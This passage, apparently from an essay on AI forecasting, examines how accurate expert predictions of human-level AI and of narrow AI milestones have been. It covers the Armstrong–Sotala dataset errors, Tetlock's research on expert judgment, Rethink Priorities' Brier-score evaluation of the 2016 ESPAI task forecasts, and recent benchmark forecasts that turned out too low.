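The comparison of experts with non-experts had a worse problem, because it counted some experts as non-experts. Grace (2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*) noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It did have a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", meaning that an expert gave a date without further reasons or someone else borrowed an expert's opinion. That column had 62 entries, exactly the number of supposed experts. An AI researcher who backed a date with a model of hardware trends had therefore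 counted as a non-expert. Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups, which helps explain why the groups looked alike. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

Armstrong then compared the predictions by the predictor's field. AGI researchers are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
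| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, though the numbers are small. AI Impacts describes an edited version of the collection in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. For the period since 2000, it includes predictions from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, and only six people in each of the other groups. The median prediction in that period was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it, so the earlier date may reflect who chooses the field rather than what they learn there. The correction removes the evidence that experts do no better than amateurs, but it does not show that they do better, because neither median date has arrived.

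The old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away holds up better. If everyone predicted the same year, the predicted wait would shrink by one year each year. AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey averages and other doubtful entries. It found almost no correlation (0.13) between the date of a prediction and the length of the wait. If anything, later predictions gave very slightly longer waits. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is a short period for detecting a trend.

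Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular claim, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live, only 12, or 22 percent, put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is close to chance, since about one in six would fall in this ten-year window if the gaps between predicted arrival and expected death were spread evenly over sixty years.

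AI Impacts also tested the claim by comparing people's ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people dated AI to the end of their own lives, older people should predict shorter waits, but the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. Many people do predict AI within their lifetimes, but they need no special motive to do so. A forty-year-old who says "twenty years" because everyone else does will usually expect to be alive then.

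### Why experts may lack skill at dating AI

Knowing a subject well does not always help people predict it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades studying 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 of their forecasts. In *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, Tschoegl and J. Scott Armstrong (2007) report that the experts did barely better, if at all, than well-informed people from outside the field. Neither group did well against simple rules. When a question had three possible outcomes, such as better, the same or worse, the forecasters often did worse than if they had given each outcome a one-in-three chance.

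Tetlock also found that people who drew on many ideas usually forecast better than people who explained everything with one favourite theory. Because the single-theory forecasters are more engaging on television, anyone who collects AI dates from interviews and op-eds will probably hear too much from them. A survey that invites everybody is less prone to this problem.

In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock called his subjects "pretty seriously overconfident". He added that the later superforecasting project had shown that forecasting talent can be found and trained, so his results don't mean that nobody can forecast. His results also come from politics and economics, and people who build AI systems may understand those systems better than a commentator understands a foreign government.

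The psychologist Daniel Kahneman is known for studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying its successes. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agree that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. A nurse who suspects that an infant has an infection usually finds out within days whether she was right. After she has seen a few hundred infants, her hunches deserve attention even when she can't explain them.

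An AI researcher who forecasts when HLMI will arrive gets no such practice. She may wait decades to find out whether she was right, and she will find out only once, when the skill is no longer useful. She also has no past cases to study. Her experience with papers, models and benchmarks may give her excellent intuitions about which experiment will work next month, but those intuitions have never been tested on the survey question. She may be unable to tell which of her intuitions to trust, since an untested one can feel as convincing as a tested one.

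Armstrong and Sotala reach a similar conclusion using a longer list of conditions that favour good expert judgment, including repetition, quick feedback and agreement among experts. They find that only one clearly applies to predicting when human-level AI will arrive, which is that people expect and tolerate some errors. They also distinguish grind, which is work of a known kind, from insight, which requires a new idea. People who have seen many projects finish can estimate how long grind will take, even for creative work such as making a video game. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because that probably depends on an idea nobody has had. Predicting the date of human-level AI from the growth of computing power assumes that the remaining work is grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that predictors often gave no argument for this assumption.

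By the same reasoning, AI researchers should be better at predicting when AI will master small tasks that are a few years away. They regularly see systems master such tasks and can compare the results with what they expected.

### The 2016 forecasts for 32 tasks

In February 2023, six and a half years after ESPAI's first round, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, scored that round's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks. It used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because none of the dates in the fixed-years format had arrived.

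In ESPAI, a task is feasible if a leading lab that chose to do it could succeed within a year. Nobody can observe that, so Rethink Priorities looked for public evidence that some system had done the task. It allowed for the extra year by checking only the forecasts for the first five and a half years. If a task became feasible at the end of that period, a lab that started at once would have finished by February 2023. This rule probably undercounts successes, because labs may have kept some results secret and may never have attempted other tasks.

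By this standard, AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, though Rethink Priorities gives a range of 7 to 15 because several of the judgments were close. It estimates that the experts had expected about nine. The table groups the tasks by their chance of being done, according to the median answers.

| Chance within 5½ years | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10 to 49% | 20 | 6 |
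| 50 to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The match is good, and it counts against the idea that AI researchers always expect too much too soon. But it mainly shows that they got the *number* of tasks right. To judge whether they knew which tasks would come first, Rethink Priorities used the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability given to a task and o is 1 if AI did the task and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21.

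That is only slightly better than always saying 50 percent. Someone could have matched it without reading the task descriptions by giving all 32 tasks the experts' average probability, about 29 percent, which would have scored 0.22. Rethink Priorities put the experts at a disadvantage by rounding most probabilities down, so that a task with a 40 percent chance counted as having 10. But estimating the probabilities from straight lines between the experts' answers doesn't help, because that also gives a score of 0.22.

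The experts had some idea of which tasks were easier. Rethink Priorities shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got a score of 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is better, at about 0.27, but still clearly worse than the experts' actual score of 0.21. Most of the experts' penalty came from the six tasks that AI did although they were each scored as having only a 10 percent chance.

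AI improved faster than researchers had expected at language and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. They had given at least an even chance to four tasks that AI did not do in time: beating the best *StarCraft* players, playing *Angry Birds* better than people, learning Atari games in twenty minutes and folding laundry. They had given less than an even chance to six tasks that AI did do, including writing simple Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions.

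Rethink Priorities also found that multiplying all the waits by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. This suggests that the experts were neither too cautious nor too bold overall. However, the comparison is sensitive to small changes, because five tasks had 50 percent dates of 5 or 5.5 years, right at the cutoff. A slightly later date drops each of them from 50 percent to 10 percent in the scoring.

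### Disputed calls and round numbers

Several of the results depended on judgment. After readers objected, Rethink Priorities changed *StarCraft* from done to not done, because the best system had reached professional level without clearly beating the very best players. It also changed explaining a computer's moves in a game from not done to done, on thin evidence. ChatGPT had explained its moves in Scrabble and described what it imagined another program was doing in *Montezuma's Revenge*. These two changes moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

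For speech transcription, the evidence came from OpenAI, which reported that its own Whisper model was very close to the accuracy of professional transcribers. The survey required only the level of a typical human, so it is probably right to count the milestone as met, but a stricter judge would have waited for an independent test. Rethink Priorities was stricter about school essays, counting that milestone as unmet in February 2023 because nobody had publicly shown a high mark for an essay written entirely by ChatGPT, which was then less than three months old.

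For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer for a 50 percent chance was exactly ten years. These tasks included assembling Lego, writing a top-forty song, outrunning people in a 5-kilometre race and discovering the laws of physics in a virtual world. Researchers are unlikely to have separately worked out the same date for such different tasks. They may have used "ten years" to mean little more than "not soon, but not very far off". By early 2023, six of the fifteen had been done, and these were the only tasks of the 32 that beat the odds.

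The survey's ten-year mark fell in the summer of 2026, and the extra year for building a system runs until 2027. Anyone can then properly score these fifteen dates, as well as the probabilities that other respondents gave for ten years, the first date they saw. People asked for a year gave a top-forty song an even chance within ten years, while those asked for a probability gave it 27.5 percent, so the results could also help show which format is more accurate.

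One reader who had been scoring the same forecasts was much less impressed by the 2022 round. Its respondents predicted that AI was about five years away from doing several tasks that the reader thought ChatGPT could do a few months later, and at least one that AI had already done. The reader suspected that the 2016 forecasts had succeeded by luck. That is hard to rule out, because there were only 32 tasks and many of them depend on the same advances in language models.

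### Later dates for tasks, earlier dates for everything

Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks across rounds and found that 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016. Yet the date for HLMI, which includes those tasks, moved 14 years earlier.

Much of the delay may simply be due to the passing of time. Suppose a forecaster thinks a task has the same chance of being done each year, with a 50 percent chance over the next ten. If it is still not done after six years and her opinion hasn't changed, she will again say ten years. Her date will then be six years later, even though she is no less confident in AI.

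For some tasks, later surveys had to produce later dates than the 2016 survey did, because respondents can't give a date before the survey and ESPAI kept asking about every task from 2016, whether or not AI had already done it. In 2016, the median forecast was an even chance that AI would win the World Series of Poker by 2019. Any answer in 2022 or 2023 had to be later than that, even from someone who knew that a program had already beaten top players. Of the 32 tasks that Rethink Priorities scored, eight had 50 percent dates that had passed by the 2022 survey.

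These effects should also have pushed HLMI later, since it had not arrived either. Its move to an earlier date therefore reflects a real change of mind, probably about language models, large enough to outweigh the passing of time. A researcher may decide, without contradiction, that robots are further from folding laundry than she thought and that general progress will be faster. People who had seen games and robots fall behind schedule did not conclude that everything would, so the HLMI date was not simply a sum of the dates for smaller tasks.

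### A bestseller before a theorem

Forecasts for several tasks also predict the order in which AI will achieve them, and that order can be wrong even if the average date is right. In 2016 the median forecasts were an even chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller within 30 years, and an even chance that it would find and prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 50. The 2023 respondents also expected the bestseller first, before 2040, and the theorems around 2045.

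Mathematics might come first because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but not whether a novel will sell. A lab can therefore train a system on millions of attempted proofs and reward the correct ones. AI companies now claim that their models are proving new theorems. If that work meets the survey's standard, mathematics would be about two decades ahead of the date forecast in 2023.

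How far such a claim counts against the forecast depends on what the company has published. An announcement without a proof shows only that the company believes it has one. If the company releases a formal proof, anyone can confirm that the conclusion follows, provided somebody has also checked that the formal statement matches the company's description of the theorem. Only mathematicians can judge whether the theorem is worth publishing. Outsiders also need to know how much people helped, for instance by choosing the problem or discarding failed attempts.

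The median answer in 2016 gave AI a 10 percent chance of producing such theorems within ten years. On a list of 32 tasks, some one-in-ten events should happen, so a clear success in 2026 would not show that every forecaster had been foolish. It would be stronger evidence against the predicted order of the tasks than against the dates, because it would suggest that researchers had misjudged which kind of work is hard for a machine.

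### Benchmarks that beat the forecasts

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check because they don't depend on judgments such as what counts as a bestseller. A September 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found that domain experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had both underestimated progress on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions that test understanding of long texts).

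The three misses in the same direction are closer to one miss than to a strong pattern, because better language models raised all three scores. Anyone who underestimated the models was bound to be wrong three times. The superforecasters made the same mistake, which is more telling. Their record came largely from geopolitics, where the best forecast is often that little will change.

More recently, LEAP's panelists underestimated progress on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent.

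The test behind these percentages had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's announcement pointed out. When the panelists answered, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The experts' forecast of 14 percent amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. On a test this short, a model with a long-run success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more problems about one time in twenty.

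LEAP also asked for the *best* score, and the best of many scores benefits from luck. Companies release new models every few months, the benchmark's problems change, and one good result is enough to settle the question at 33 percent or more. Panelists who estimated the leading model's typical score, rather than the highest score any model would get, were likely to answer too low. If this was a mistake, not all panelists made it, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030.

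### Why the errors point in opposite directions

Early forecasts of human-level AI were often too soon, and recent forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too late. Part of this pattern arises because only some forecasting errors can be detected, so it doesn't by itself show that experts used to be too optimistic and have since become too cautious.

Because HLMI has not arrived, every forecast date for it that has passed was too early, and no forecast can yet be shown to be too late. Someone who said in 1972 that HLMI would take fifty years has already been proved wrong. Someone who said two hundred years may turn out to be much further off, but it is too soon to tell.

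The LEAP forecast has the opposite problem. It covered all of 2026, so a high score early in the year was enough to prove it too low. If the experts had forecast 60 percent, nobody could have proved that too high until the year ended. People who announce misses as soon as they happen will therefore report underestimates before overestimates.

The 2016 tasks avoid most of this bias, because Rethink Priorities picked one cutoff and counted the tasks on both sides of it. The errors nearly cancelled out, with ten tasks done against about nine expected, but language tasks were ahead of schedule and robot tasks were behind. The three benchmarks in the 2022 tournament and the one in LEAP all test language, mathematics or code. Forecasts about robots handling laundry and Lego might have made the same experts look too optimistic.

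### From a benchmark error to an HLMI date

There is no sensible way to use the errors in benchmark forecasts to correct an HLMI date. LEAP's experts dated a LiveCodeBench Pro score about five years too late, and their conditional date for AGI is 2050. Subtracting five years gives 2045. But the score also arrived in a small fraction of the time they had expected, perhaps a fiftieth, and shrinking the wait for AGI in the same proportion would put it a few months away. A programming test gives no reason to prefer one correction over the other, or to make either.

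A high score also covers only part of what HLMI requires. If the last task machines master is surgery or running a restaurant, faster progress in programming may not bring the date forward unless it speeds up research on everything else, which the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect it to do. Their model at least lets them calculate how much a surprise about coding should change the date. Someone who gave 2047 on instinct has no such rule and may change the date by any amount.

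Rethink Priorities also cautions that its good result on five-year accuracy may not carry over to forecasts for several decades. Some evidence suggests that people who forecast well on one topic also do so on others, but Rethink Priorities had found none on whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term ones. A researcher can be right about next year's models because she knows what the labs are training now, but that knowledge is of little use in forecasting 2047.

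Errors in benchmark forecasts should still affect what people believe. A forecaster who dated HLMI late because she thought AI would struggle with hard programming problems no longer has that reason, and should look for another or change the date. If she had expected programming to be easy and household repairs to be hard, AI's progress in programming would give her little reason to change it. The published medians combine both kinds of forecaster, but LEAP could separate them because it collects written reasons.

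The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like this one and see what else they believe. If they expect AGI earlier than the rest of the panel does, that will be a better reason to move the date than the benchmark score itself, though not a conclusive one. After a period of rapid progress, the most accurate forecasters will include many who always expect rapid progress. The institute would need to follow them through a slower period to tell which of them are skilled.
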